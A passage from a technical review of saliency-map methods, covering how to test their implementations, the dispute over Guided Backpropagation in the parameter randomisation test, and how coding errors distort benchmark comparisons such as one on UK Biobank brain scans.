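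| First image's mask used for the whole batch | With a batch | Yes | – | With a batch | No | No |
| Map stretched over an uncropped photograph | No | No | No | No | No | Perhaps |

No single column of the table is sufficient. The second program does well only because it is assumed to be correct and independent. For example, if both programs use the same model object and hooks remain on it, both compute altered gradients.

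### Inserting known errors

A test suite can have bugs too, such as a comparison that never runs or a tolerance so wide that every map passes. Software engineers check for this with mutation testing. They insert one small error at a time into a working program, and the share of these altered programs, called mutants, that fail at least one test is the mutation score. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles*, five studies measured accuracy on cases with known answers, and the remaining seven used the mutation score.

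For Guided Backpropagation, the original three-unit network and five mutants are enough to show how this works:

| Inserted error | Map at (1, 2), should be (4, 0) | Map at (2, 1), should be (7, −3) | Map at (1, 1), should be (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the backward gate | (3, −1) | (6, −4) | (3, −1) |
| Remove the forward gate | (7, −3) | (7, −3) | (7, −3) |
| Clamp only the finished map | (3, 0) | (6, 0) | (3, 0) |
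| Clamp at every layer | (4, 0) | (7, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Let an input of exactly zero through | (4, 0) | (7, −3) | (7, −3) |

The first input catches three of the five mutants. Adding $(2,1)$ catches the mutant that clamps at every layer, and adding $(1,1)$ catches the one that treats zero differently. Facebook's TorchRay does the same thing as the last mutant, so whether it counts as an error depends on which reading of the definition the tester wrote down at the start.

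The suite should also accept changes that don't alter the map, such as clamping before the ReLU's mask instead of after it. For the checks on the real model, useful errors to insert include replacing one ReLU module with a function call and failing to remove one hook.

### XAI-Units and hand-built models

Unit tests are small programs that each check one behaviour of a piece of software. Lee and colleagues applied this idea to attribution methods in their benchmark, XAI-Units. They set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network has one known behaviour, and paired each one with synthetic data. For example, one network computes a weighted sum, and in another a yes/no feature cancels the effect of a numerical one. For most of these networks, the expected score of a feature is the change in output when the feature is set to a baseline, usually zero.

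Lee and colleagues tested Captum's versions of DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, KernelSHAP, Shapley value sampling and LIME. They did not test Guided Backpropagation or Grad-CAM. LIME and KernelSHAP fit a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, while Shapley value sampling adds features in many different orders and averages each feature's effect. Each run used 1,000 test points, and Lee and colleagues repeated it five times.

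All the methods had little or no error on the weighted sum. When features cancelled each other, the three gradient-based methods had a mean squared error of 0.175, and Shapley value sampling had one of 0.055. Lee and colleagues suggest that the cancellation pushes the hidden layers' gradients to zero, so both features get a score of zero.

A hand-built classifier in the benchmark also exposed the normalisation problem in Captum's DeepLIFT described earlier. DeepLIFT's average error on this classifier was 62.9, or 0.991 when it explained the logits without the normalisation, while every other method had an error of 0.000. A copy of the DeepLIFT README on Ecosyste.ms supports Lee and colleagues' reading of the method, since it explains the logits and suggests normalising them to sum to zero across classes.

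On trained networks, the same DeepLIFT code had an error of 0.002, lower than the 0.006 for Integrated Gradients. Someone who tested only trained networks would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

However, XAI-Units tests whether a method gives the scores that XAI-Units' designers want, not whether the code follows the method's definition. Suppose a network returns $x$ if a yes/no feature $c$ is 0 and $3x$ if $c$ is 1. At $x = 1$, $c = 1$, the output is 3. XAI-Units' formula for interacting features gives $x$ all 3 points and $c$ none, because it removes $x$ first, and $c$ has no effect once $x$ is 0. The Shapley value averages over both orders of removal and gives $x$ 2 points and $c$ 1. A correct Shapley implementation therefore gets a non-zero error, and Shapley value sampling had an error of 0.073 on this type of network.

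One of the benchmark's expected scores conflicts with its description. In the test for "pertinent negatives", a feature value of zero is meaningful, like a heart rate of 0. Lee and colleagues write that such a feature should ideally get a non-zero score. But their formula calculates the expected score by setting the feature to zero and measuring the change, so a feature that is already zero gets an expected score of zero.

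Faulty code can also get better general quality scores than correct code. For Boolean formulas, XAI-Units uses infidelity, one of two metrics that Kokhlikyan and colleagues built into Captum. For gradient-type maps, infidelity multiplies a random change in the input by the map, compares the result with the actual change in the output, and averages the squared difference. In the three-unit network at $(1,2)$, a small change $(I_1, I_2)$ changes the output by $3I_1 - I_2$, but the correct Guided Backpropagation map gives $4I_1$. With independent random changes of standard deviation 0.1, the correct map's infidelity is about 0.02. A program whose hooks never run returns the plain gradient and gets 0, the best possible score.

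*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar benchmark for chemistry. It uses 14 networks with weights set by hand, each of which detects one chemical pattern in a molecule. Each network has two versions with different final steps, and both versions classified millions of molecules without error. With one final step, Integrated Gradients ranked the pattern's atoms above all others in every molecule that contained it for 11 of the 14 patterns, but it did so for only one pattern when the final step took a maximum over the atoms. A method's score can therefore depend on how the network computes its answer, so a poor score is not evidence of a bug.

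Matuszek and colleagues attribute any deviation from the known pattern to the explainer, since the network is correct by construction. But the deviation could come from either the method or its code.

### The dispute over PyXAI

PyXAI is a library that explains decision trees and related models with logic instead of gradients. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues state in *PyXAI* that the library uses the model itself to generate explanations, "ensuring them to be faithful". In 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva reported many incorrect explanations from the library in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*.

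PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*. They admitted one bug, which affected random forests that sort inputs into two classes. When equal numbers of trees voted for each class, the program didn't apply its tie-break rule properly, which sometimes led to wrong explanations. The developers fixed the bug and published the study's three examples as files alongside the fix, so anyone can rerun them after later changes.

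The reply attributes most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. PyXAI instead finds minimal sets of the trees' conditions that guarantee it. The reply gives the example of a model that approves a patient if they are over 5 and either not over 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, age alone guarantees approval, so the only explanation under Marques-Silva's definition is "age = 25". PyXAI returns two explanations, "over 5 and not over 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". The second is correct under PyXAI's definition but wrong under Marques-Silva's, because vaccination status is unnecessary once age is known.

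The developers are right that a test against the wrong specification can't show that code is incorrect. They also say some of the errors arose because the study ran PyXAI without the rules that link its conditions, for example that anyone over 30 is also over 5. But if users can leave these rules out and still get a result, the library's guarantee depends on a setting. Marques-Silva, who co-wrote the study, argues that formal guarantees matter only if people can check the programs for bugs. The tie-break error supports his argument because it was a mistake even under PyXAI's own definition.

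### What a paper should report

Readers can repeat these tests only if a paper states what its authors ran. Koenen and Wright list the version of every package, note which ones ran in separate environments, and publish the code for their comparison. A paper with saliency maps should give at least the following:

- the definition it follows, with any departures from it
- the library, its version, the class or function, and every setting that differs from the default
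- the framework version, the model weights, and any changes to the model, such as replaced ReLUs
- the class and whether the program explains its logit or its probability
- the exact name of the layer, if the method needs one
- the baseline, the number of steps and the integration rule, or the LRP rule for each layer
- the treatment of sign and colour channels, the upsampling, the rescaling, and what happened to blank maps
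- the tests that the code passed, with the largest difference found in each

For Grad-CAM, one sentence can give much of the implementation detail: "We used Captum 0.6.0's `LayerGradCam` with `relu_attributions=True` on the logit of the predicted class, at `layer4` of torchvision's ResNet-50, with bilinear upsampling and no rescaling."

According to *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), researchers who compare their method with earlier variants of LIME often choose S-LIME or BayLIME because these come with code. An error in that code can therefore affect every comparison that uses it.

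Publishing a small file with a few preprocessed inputs, their logits and the raw maps also helps, because other researchers can compare their own programs' output with the original numbers even when the old software no longer runs.

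## A disputed case: Guided Backpropagation in the parameter randomisation test

The parameter randomisation test replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers and measures how much its saliency maps change. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that stays the same can't depend on what it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test and reported that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail it. They concluded that methods failing the test are unsuitable for tasks such as debugging a model.

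In *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, Sriram and Conati (2023) reported that both methods pass and that the 2018 code for them had been faulty. The 2018 result might therefore be due to a bug rather than to the methods themselves.

### How the test works

The cascading form of the test starts at the layer nearest the output. The tester gives that layer random weights and computes a new map, then randomises the next layer down as well and computes another, continuing until the whole network is random. This shows how far down the randomisation must go before the map changes. In the other form, the tester randomises one layer at a time, restoring it before moving on, to see which individual layers affect the map.

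Adebayo and colleagues ran both forms of the test on Inception v3, a photograph classifier that they randomised in 17 steps, and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution and got the same results with a uniform distribution.

To compare maps, they used rank correlation with and without the signs of the scores, a measure of how similar the edges are, and SSIM, the structural similarity index. SSIM compares two images $a$ and $b$ one small window at a time:

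$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance between the two windows. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images and about 0 for unrelated ones. When Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, the average was 0.00027.

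SSIM also depends on scale. If every value in a map with mean zero is halved, its SSIM with the original map is $2\cdot0.5/(1+0.25)=0.8$, although the pattern is the same. Maps therefore need a common scale before they are compared, and Adebayo and colleagues rescaled theirs to the interval from −1 to 1.

### What the 2018 paper reported

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did. Adebayo and colleagues report that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "show no change regardless of model degradation" in the cascading test. In the one-layer test, the maps from these two methods stayed almost the same whichever layer was randomised, including the first convolution. Sriram and Conati describe the result more narrowly, as insensitivity to the "bottom layers", but the 2018 text doesn't include that restriction.

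The original claim was strong. In an example in the appendix, the guided map from a trained Inception v4 for an X-ray from a contest on estimating children's bone age was "virtually indistinguishable" from the one from a completely random network.

Adebayo and colleagues set no threshold for passing. They inspected the maps and considered the metrics together, but the metrics didn't always agree. Grad-CAM passed, although its SSIM curve on Inception v3 was at the top with those of the two methods that failed. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomised, while the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the image, which keeps its outline in the map. Sriram and Conati rightly object that Adebayo and colleagues never say whether these two methods passed, and that results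 for a few example images may not hold for a whole dataset.

### The bug

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, repeated the test with other software and got different guided maps. They report in a footnote that they confirmed a bug in the 2018 implementation that caused the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM to "remain identical for early layers" (those nearest the input).

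Adebayo and colleagues then corrected their paper. Its public record lists two versions from October 2018 and a third from November 2020, with the comment "Updating Guided Backprop experiments due to bug". According to the comment, the results and conclusions remain the same. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the results in the earlier versions as "significantly different" and "even more extreme". The two descriptions are compatible if the comment refers to the verdicts. In that case, Guided Backpropagation would still fail after the correction, but its maps would now react once the random weights reached the early layers.

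The three-unit network from the discussion of Guided Backpropagation, again with the input $(1,2)$, shows why a correct program's output has to change there. Suppose the tester first replaces the output weights 4, −1 and 3 with 2, −3 and 1, then restores them and replaces the hidden weights with the rows $(-1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,-1)$.

| Program | Trained network | Random output weights | Random hidden weights |
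|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Guided Backpropagation | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (−4, 4) |
| Guided hooks never run | (3, −1) | (−1, −3) | (−6, 4) |
| Guided pass on an old copy of the trained network | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |

After rescaling, the correct map is the same before and after the change to the output weights, though other random weights could change it because so few units are active here. But the last step of the backward pass multiplies by the first layer's weights, so replacing those with random numbers almost always changes the map. Only the program with the old copy returns the same map every time.

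Sixt and colleagues describe the bug's symptom but not its cause. The cause may have been an old copy of the weights, which would produce that symptom and fits two details in the 2018 paper.

The first comes from a separate test in which Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The guided maps changed visibly, though they still highlighted plausible parts of the digits. A program that keeps an old copy could behave this way if it loaded each newly trained network from scratch but missed weights that the tester overwrote in memory.

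The second is the paper's finding that Guided Grad-CAM did not change. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided map by the Grad-CAM map, and the paper reports that the Grad-CAM map did change. If the guided map stays fixed, the product must change too, unless the guided map is zero wherever the Grad-CAM map changed. For example, if the guided map is 1, 2 at two pixels and the Grad-CAM map goes from 2, 1 to 0, 3, the product goes from 2, 2 to 0, 6. Either the Grad-CAM factor also came from old weights, or "no change" was a loose description of maps that looked alike.

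The formula for Guided Backpropagation in the 2018 appendix has both gates and matches that of Springenberg and colleagues, so the definition was not the problem.

### The challenge by Sriram and Conati

Sriram and Conati wanted to give the one-layer test a fixed pass mark. They applied it to five image classifiers, using 900 photographs from the ImageNet validation set and the Captum library. For each network they made a series of copies with one random layer each:

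| Network | Copies with one random layer |
|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 17 |
| VGG-16 | 13 |
| MobileNetV2 | 19 |
| ResNet-18 | 8 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 |

The test covered seven methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and LIME. A map counts as changed if its SSIM with the original map is below 0.99. A method's sensitivity is 1 − SSIM, averaged over all layers and then over all images, and the method passes if its sensitivity is at least 0.01.

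All seven methods passed on all five networks. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had the lowest scores on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and higher ones on Inception v3 and MobileNetV2. The other methods scored consistently high.

Because this contradicted the 2018 result, Sriram and Conati contacted Adebayo, who referred them to the paper by Sixt and colleagues. Sriram and Conati concluded from that paper that the 2018 implementations "were flawed, resulting in the insensitive saliency maps". They don't identify an error in the code, and conclude only that it is unclear whether Adebayo and colleagues would have reached the same verdict with correct code.

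This casts doubt on the verdict only if the 2018 code was faulty, the fault caused the failure, and correct code passes.

The 2018 code was faulty, as its authors acknowledged in 2020, but it is more doubtful that the fault caused the failure. The footnote attributes to the bug only the maps that stayed identical at the early layers. In the main text, Sixt and colleagues report from their own experiments, run with other software, that Guided Backpropagation maps also stay identical when only the last layer is random. So Adebayo referred Sriram and Conati to a paper that confirms both the bug and the failure. The original authors also gave their own answer to the question Sriram and Conati leave open, writing in the comment on the 2020 version that the conclusions did not change.

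That leaves the claim that correct code passes, for which the evidence is Sriram and Conati's own experiment.

### A pass mark of 0.99

The threshold comes from picture-quality research by Wang and colleagues (2004), in which people compared low-resolution pictures with high-resolution ones. In Sriram and Conati's table, an SSIM of 0.99 or more means "excellent" perceived similarity, 0.95 to 0.99 means "good", and 0.88 to 0.95 means "fair". Two saliency maps with an SSIM of 0.98 therefore count as different, although most people would probably see them as identical.

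A short calculation shows how small a change is enough. Add random noise with mean zero to a map, and let $r$ be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the map. Ignoring the two constants, the formula for SSIM becomes

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2}{2+r},$$

which equals 0.99 when $r$ is about 0.02. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 14% of the map's own.

Sriram and Conati chose this threshold deliberately because they wanted to know whether a map changes at all, and they note that some uses may call for a stricter standard. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether the maps differ substantially, so a pair of maps with an SSIM of 0.97 could fail by the 2018 standard and pass by the 2023 one, even with identical code.

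Averaging makes the test even more lenient. For a single image, Sriram and Conati's definition requires the map to change for every layer. For a dataset, they compare only the average sensitivity with 0.01. Suppose that randomising 16 of the 17 layers in Inception v3 leaves a method's map unchanged, and randomising the remaining one lowers the SSIM to 0.8. The average sensitivity is $0.2/17\approx0.012$, so the method passes.

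A correct Guided Backpropagation program is likely to pass the parameter randomisation test just because its map has to change when the first layer is randomised. Passing therefore gives almost no information about the other layers.

On VGG-16, the test may also have skipped the most important layers. The network has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. Sriram and Conati made 13 randomised copies, so they seem to have randomised only the convolutional layers. If so, they never tested the last layer, for which Sixt and colleagues found identical guided maps.

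### Two networks where Captum may not have applied the rule

Sriram and Conati suggest several reasons why the two guided methods scored low on some networks and high on others. For VGG-16, they suggest that its many ReLUs matter because randomising ReLU layers would not affect Guided Backpropagation, but a ReLU has no weights to randomise. For the ResNets they point to the skip connections, and for Inception v3 and MobileNetV2 to the way these networks split large convolutions into smaller ones.

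Captum's hooks suggest a simpler explanation, because they cover only `nn.ReLU` modules. In torchvision, VGG-16 and the ResNets use these modules, but MobileNetV2 uses `nn.ReLU6`, and Inception v3 calls ReLU as a function inside its convolution blocks. If Sriram and Conati used torchvision's models unchanged, Captum returned the plain gradient on exactly the two networks where "Guided Backpropagation" scored high. Its Guided Grad-CAM maps would have contained the same error.

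This would explain the whole pattern, since the plain gradient scores high in everyone's version of the test. It would also remove most of the conflict with the 2018 paper, because Sriram and Conati contrast their result with the original one using Inception v3, and the guided rule would never have run on that network.

It remains an inference until someone compares Captum's guided map with the signed plain gradient on both networks. The published scores for the plain gradient can't replace this check, because Captum's Saliency class drops the signs by default, which changes the SSIM.

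### Measurements with other code

Sixt and colleagues provide better evidence on how a correct program behaves. They ran the cascading test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet photographs, using the innvestigate and deeplift packages, to which they added support for ResNet skip connections.

For one group of methods, which includes Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet and the most common forms of LRP, the SSIM stayed close to 1 even after some of the convolutional layers were randomised. The maps from the other methods changed. DeepLIFT was the only method with a modified backward rule that passed, apart from the basic LRP rule, which equals gradient times input in these networks. DeepLIFT's result shows that the test could detect a change in such a method.

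In a second experiment, Sixt and colleagues left the weights unchanged and compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the first group and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest.

Their third experiment doesn't depend on any class. They replaced the signal at a layer near the output with random numbers and carried it back towards the input. They repeated this with other random numbers and compared the resulting signals by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two arrays differ only by a positive factor and near 0 if they are unrelated. With five random signals for each of the 200 images, the similarity reached at least 0.99 for all the modified methods except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule. For those methods, the signal near the input therefore retains very little information from the later layers.

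Using different software doesn't guarantee that any of it is correct. Koenen and Wright found a likely error in innvestigate that concerned only an LRP rule, but they didn't test Guided Backpropagation. The agreement between studies is more reassuring. Sixt and colleagues and Sriram and Conati had two networks in common, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and on these the guided maps reacted least or nearly least in both studies. One study called this a failure and the other a pass because their standards differed.

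### Why random weights change so little

Theory also predicts the failure. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. Adebayo and colleagues summarise the paper as saying that, under certain conditions, these methods do not respond when the weights change, particularly to random normal values, and seem to recover part of the input image.

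A network with one hidden layer shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be the image, $w_i$ the weights of hidden unit $i$, and $v_i$ its output weight. The Guided Backpropagation map is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}(w_i\cdot x>0)\,\max(v_i,0).$$

Suppose all the weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The forward gate keeps only units with $w_i\cdot x>0$, whose weights resemble the image at least slightly. Everything in these weights that is unrelated to $x$ tends to cancel in the sum, while the part along $x$ adds up. The backward gate keeps only positive output weights, so nothing can cancel that part. On average the map is

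$$\frac{N}{2\pi}\cdot\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert},$$

which is the image itself, multiplied by a constant.

With 100 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, the cosine similarity between the guided map and the image is about 0.95. If the tester draws new random output weights, the similarity between the old and new guided maps is about 0.94. The same comparison for the plain gradient gives around 0, give or take 0.1, because half of its output weights are negative and the part along $x$ cancels too.

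A convolutional network applies the same weights to many small patches, so the recovered picture is built from patches and shows edges and textures. Adebayo and colleagues ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, and found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants.

The calculation assumes random weights, which a trained network doesn't have. It proves that correct code can behave this way, but not that it does so in VGG-16. The evidence for VGG-16 comes from measurements by Sixt and colleagues, who say their results agree with the theory of Nie and colleagues.

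LRP fails for a different reason. When α is 1 and β is 0, each layer's backward step multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches one in which all columns point in the same direction. Multiplying the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

by itself shows the effect. The cosine similarity between its two columns is 0.8. For $A^2$ it is 0.976, and for $A^3$ it is 0.997. Once the columns are parallel, the signal from the last layer can change only the scale of the map, or its sign. The proof doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, where the additional gate makes the backward pass nonlinear.

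### Whether the task decides the outcome

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raise an objection that would apply even if all the code were correct. They argue that the tasks Adebayo and colleagues used introduce a form of confounding, so the experiments don't fully establish that the maps are insensitive to the model. They support this with their own experiments on simple tasks.

A photograph of one bird on a plain background shows how a task can have this effect. A map from the trained network highlights the bird because the network uses it, and a map from a random network highlights it because the bird contains nearly all the edges in the picture and little else could produce a signal. The two maps look alike, but this doesn't prove that the first one ignores the trained weights. If the picture had two objects and only one determined the answer, a good map would change when the weights were randomised.

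This is a serious objection to drawing conclusions from similar maps of single objects, and most ImageNet photographs show one main object. It is a weaker objection to the finding about Guided Backpropagation, whose maps for the cat and the dog in Selvaraju and colleagues' photograph looked nearly the same. Sixt and colleagues found the same for LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 on a picture of a Persian cat and a spaniel. The position of the object can't explain the similarity in these pictures, because the two animals are in different parts of each picture.

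The objection does limit what users can conclude from a failure. Sixt and colleagues themselves note that independence from the later layers may not be too problematic in some applications. In brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, for example, small local features predict the disease and the whole brain is affected, so a map of such features can still be informative.

### What is settled and what would settle the rest

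The 2018 code had a bug, and the claim that randomising any layer leaves guided maps unchanged was too strong. Theory and tests with separate software on two large networks support the weaker claim that randomising the later layers hardly changes the maps. Sriram and Conati's experiment doesn't contradict this, because a method can pass their test even if it is sensitive to only one layer.

Nobody has published a comparison that shows how much of the original Inception v3 result was due to the bug. It would require running four programs on the same network: the 2018 code, the corrected 2020 code, innvestigate and Captum. For Captum, the tester would first have to replace every functional ReLU with its own `nn.ReLU` module. All four programs should use the same images, trained weights and random weights for each layer, since new random draws would introduce differences unrelated to the code.

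The tester would then compare the raw maps layer by layer. If the corrected code, innvestigate and Captum agree, their SSIM curves show how Guided Backpropagation behaves on Inception v3, and the difference between those curves and the 2018 curve is the effect of the bug. Running Captum again on the unmodified network would show whether Sriram and Conati's high scores came from the plain gradient. The same runs should include Guided Grad-CAM, whose 2018 result is harder to explain.

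The parameter randomisation test is a poor test of whether code follows a definition. A correct Guided Backpropagation program fails it. If the guided hooks never run, the program returns the plain gradient, which passes. A developer who treated failure as a sign of a bug might change the correct program until it returned the wrong map.

One step of the test is still useful for checking code. If the tester randomises only the first layer and a gradient-based map stays identical to the last digit, the program is almost certainly not using the network's current weights. This check takes one extra backward pass and would have exposed the symptom that Sixt and colleagues reported in 2020.

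## How implementation errors change comparisons between methods

Papers that compare saliency methods usually present a table with one row per method. Each row gives the score of one implementation, but readers take it as a property of the method. An error in the implementation can raise or lower the score, and testing more images doesn't remove this effect, because every image goes through the same code.

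### A reversed ranking

Many benchmarks score a map by the share of its total that falls on a known object. In the earlier 2 × 2 Grad-CAM example, suppose the object fills the top left cell and another method scores 0.70. The correct Grad-CAM map is 2, 0, 1, 0 (top row first), so its share is 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67.

| Grad-CAM code | Map | Share on the object | Against the rival's 0.70 | Share after keeping only the highest cell |
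|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 0.67 | Loses | 1 |
| Positive gradients only | 6, 0, 2, 0 | 0.75 | Wins | 1 |
| No last ReLU, rescaled to 0–1 | 1, 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.50 | Loses | 1 |
| Cell-by-cell product | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 0 | Loses | 0 |

The rival method beats correct Grad-CAM by 0.03 but loses to the version that uses only positive gradients. It beats the version without the last ReLU by 0.20. A paper that proposes the rival could easily contain the missing-ReLU error, because researchers have little reason to debug a baseline that their method already beats.

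The last column shows that post-processing can hide an error. If the benchmark keeps only the highest cell, the first three programs all score 1. The same bug can therefore determine the result of one benchmark and have no effect on another.

The benchmark also assumes that the network's evidence is on the object. In the earlier network with the flattened layer, the one cell that raised the logit was off the object, so the cell-by-cell product (HiResCAM) scores 0 for highlighting it.

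### Several rows from one computation

If the hooks for Guided Backpropagation never run, the code computes the plain gradient instead, and both methods get the same score in the table. A reader may conclude that the guided rule makes no difference.

If an implementation of Guided Backpropagation actually returns the plain gradient, the error also distorts any ranking based on agreement between methods. Suppose the correct maps have a correlation of 0.3 between the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, 0.4 between the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, and 0.5 between Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM then agrees best with the others, with an average correlation of 0.45. With the error, the plain gradient and the supposed Guided Backpropagation maps correlate perfectly and average 0.7 each, while Grad-CAM drops to 0.4 and ranks last.

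Hooks left on the model can make even more methods give identical results. If a benchmark runs Guided Backpropagation first on the three-unit network without biases and doesn't remove its hooks, the plain gradient and gradient times input at $(1,2)$ also come out as $(4,0)$, instead of $(3,-1)$ and $(3,-2)$, and the benchmark would report perfect agreement between the three methods.

When two methods share a component, a bug in it can affect the results of both. In the 2018 parameter randomisation results, one bug affected both Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so their failures were not independent evidence.

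### A benchmark on 45,000 brain scans

*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* compares saliency methods on brain scans and concludes that Grad-CAM and LRP fail while SmoothGrad is reliable. This matters because Grad-CAM and LRP are the most common saliency methods in brain imaging. One review the paper cites lists 23 uses of Grad-CAM or CAM and 5 of LRP.

The researchers trained 3D versions of ResNet-50 on scans from about 45,000 UK Biobank participants to predict quantities whose source in the brain they knew. The raw volume of the hippocampus, for example, is a poor choice because it correlates with head size and age, and a network could infer it from other regions. They therefore computed the main patterns of variation across measurements of other regions, used these to predict hippocampal volume by linear regression, and trained the network on the part that the regression left unexplained.

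To check this correction, they trained more networks on scans with the relevant region blanked out. $R^2$, the share of variance the network explains, was then at most 0.04 for nine of ten such targets and 0.31 for the other, the brain stem. The benchmark also includes two artificial diseases, each of which combines two corrected measurements with the volume of white matter lesions and the participant's age.

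A map counts as a hit if the correct region is among the three regions with the strongest scores. It counts as a false positive if any score more than 2 cm from the correct region exceeds the 99th percentile of the scores within 2 cm of it. The table gives the share of participants with each outcome. The LRP columns use the α-β rule with α = 2 and β = −1, except in the final layer, which uses the ε-rule. In the second LRP column, the first layer instead uses a "flat" rule, which spreads relevance evenly over a neuron's inputs.

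| Prediction target | LRP, false positives | LRP with flat first layer, false positives | SmoothGrad, false positives | Grad-CAM at last layer group, hits | Grad-CAM at third layer group, hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum intensity | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Putamen intensity | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Caudate volume | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Hippocampus volume | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
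| Short insular gyrus thickness | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Postcentral gyrus thickness | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Orbital gyrus area | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Gyrus rectus area | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

SmoothGrad scored a hit in at least 99% of participants for every target. The researchers also report a statistically significant advantage over LRP and Grad-CAM (p < 0.00001). That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a significance test can't detect faulty code or an unsuitable setting.

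### Why LRP did badly

LRP's results depend on its settings. Changing the rule at the first layer alone reduced false positives for all eight targets, from an average of 0.54 to 0.36. The same change helped on every target in a second pair of LRP variants, which propagate only positive contributions through most layers. Gradient times input, which the researchers identify with the basic LRP rule, performed well. They conclude that the LRP framework itself isn't the problem, and suspect that rule sets chosen for photographs draw relevance toward high-contrast edges, such as those around the brain's fluid-filled ventricles. They moved their detailed analysis of LRP's settings to a separate manuscript.

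An error in the code could also have contributed. All four LRP variants ran in Zennit with the same conversion of the network, so a fault in that conversion would affect all four rows. ResNet-50 has 16 skip connections, each of which adds a block's input to its output. If the two terms are 3 and 1 and their sum has a relevance of 4, LRP should assign them relevances of 3 and 1. Code that treats the addition as an ordinary gradient step assigns 4 to each, which doubles the total relevance.

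Zennit's ready-made ResNet conversion handles these additions, but only in torchvision's own ResNet classes. The brain networks came from a separate repository, so the conversion would have missed their additions unless the researchers adapted it. It would have worked in their comparison on photographs, which used a torchvision ResNet-50. Without that adaptation, the code would make LRP do well on photographs and badly on brain images, the same contrast that the researchers attribute to the difference between the two kinds of image.

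This hypothesis can't explain everything, because LRP also did badly when the researchers repeated the benchmark with a DenseNet-121, which concatenates feature maps instead of adding them. Running the LRP code on a tiny 3D network with one skip connection would show whether the conversion works.

### Why Grad-CAM did badly

Grad-CAM's coarse grid puts it at a disadvantage even when the code is correct. In three dimensions, a region half as wide as a grid cell in each direction fills only one eighth of that cell. Even if Grad-CAM highlights only the correct cell, seven eighths of the highlighted volume lies outside the region. Neighbouring regions in the same cell also get nearly the same score, which makes a hit less likely. SmoothGrad doesn't have this limit because it scores every point of the scan separately.

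Averaging SmoothGrad's scores over the same grid cells would separate the effect of the grid from the effect of Grad-CAM's weights. The researchers instead tried Grad-CAM at earlier layers with finer grids. Its average hit rate fell from 0.38 at the last layer group to 0.23 at the third, but results for individual targets depended heavily on the layer. The rate rose from 0.06 to 0.65 for the hippocampus and fell from 0.84 to 0.08 for the caudate. A study that tested only one of these regions at one of these layers could have reached the opposite conclusion.

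The treatment of signs may also have put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. The researchers took the absolute value of every brain map because they wanted to know which regions mattered in either direction, but Grad-CAM's final ReLU had already removed the negative scores. Suppose that before this ReLU, a map has a score of −3 in the correct region and 1 elsewhere. Taking absolute values at that point would put three quarters of the total in the correct region, while applying the ReLU first leaves none there.

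Such maps are likely in this benchmark because the networks predict numbers that are negative for below-average participants. In a ResNet, the prediction is the average of the CAM map plus a bias, so a negative prediction often comes from negative cells in the map. Negative predictions can't easily explain the zeros for the putamen, though, because Grad-CAM should still have found it in some participants with above-average values. Leaving out the last ReLU and then taking absolute values would show how much of the failure comes from the signs.

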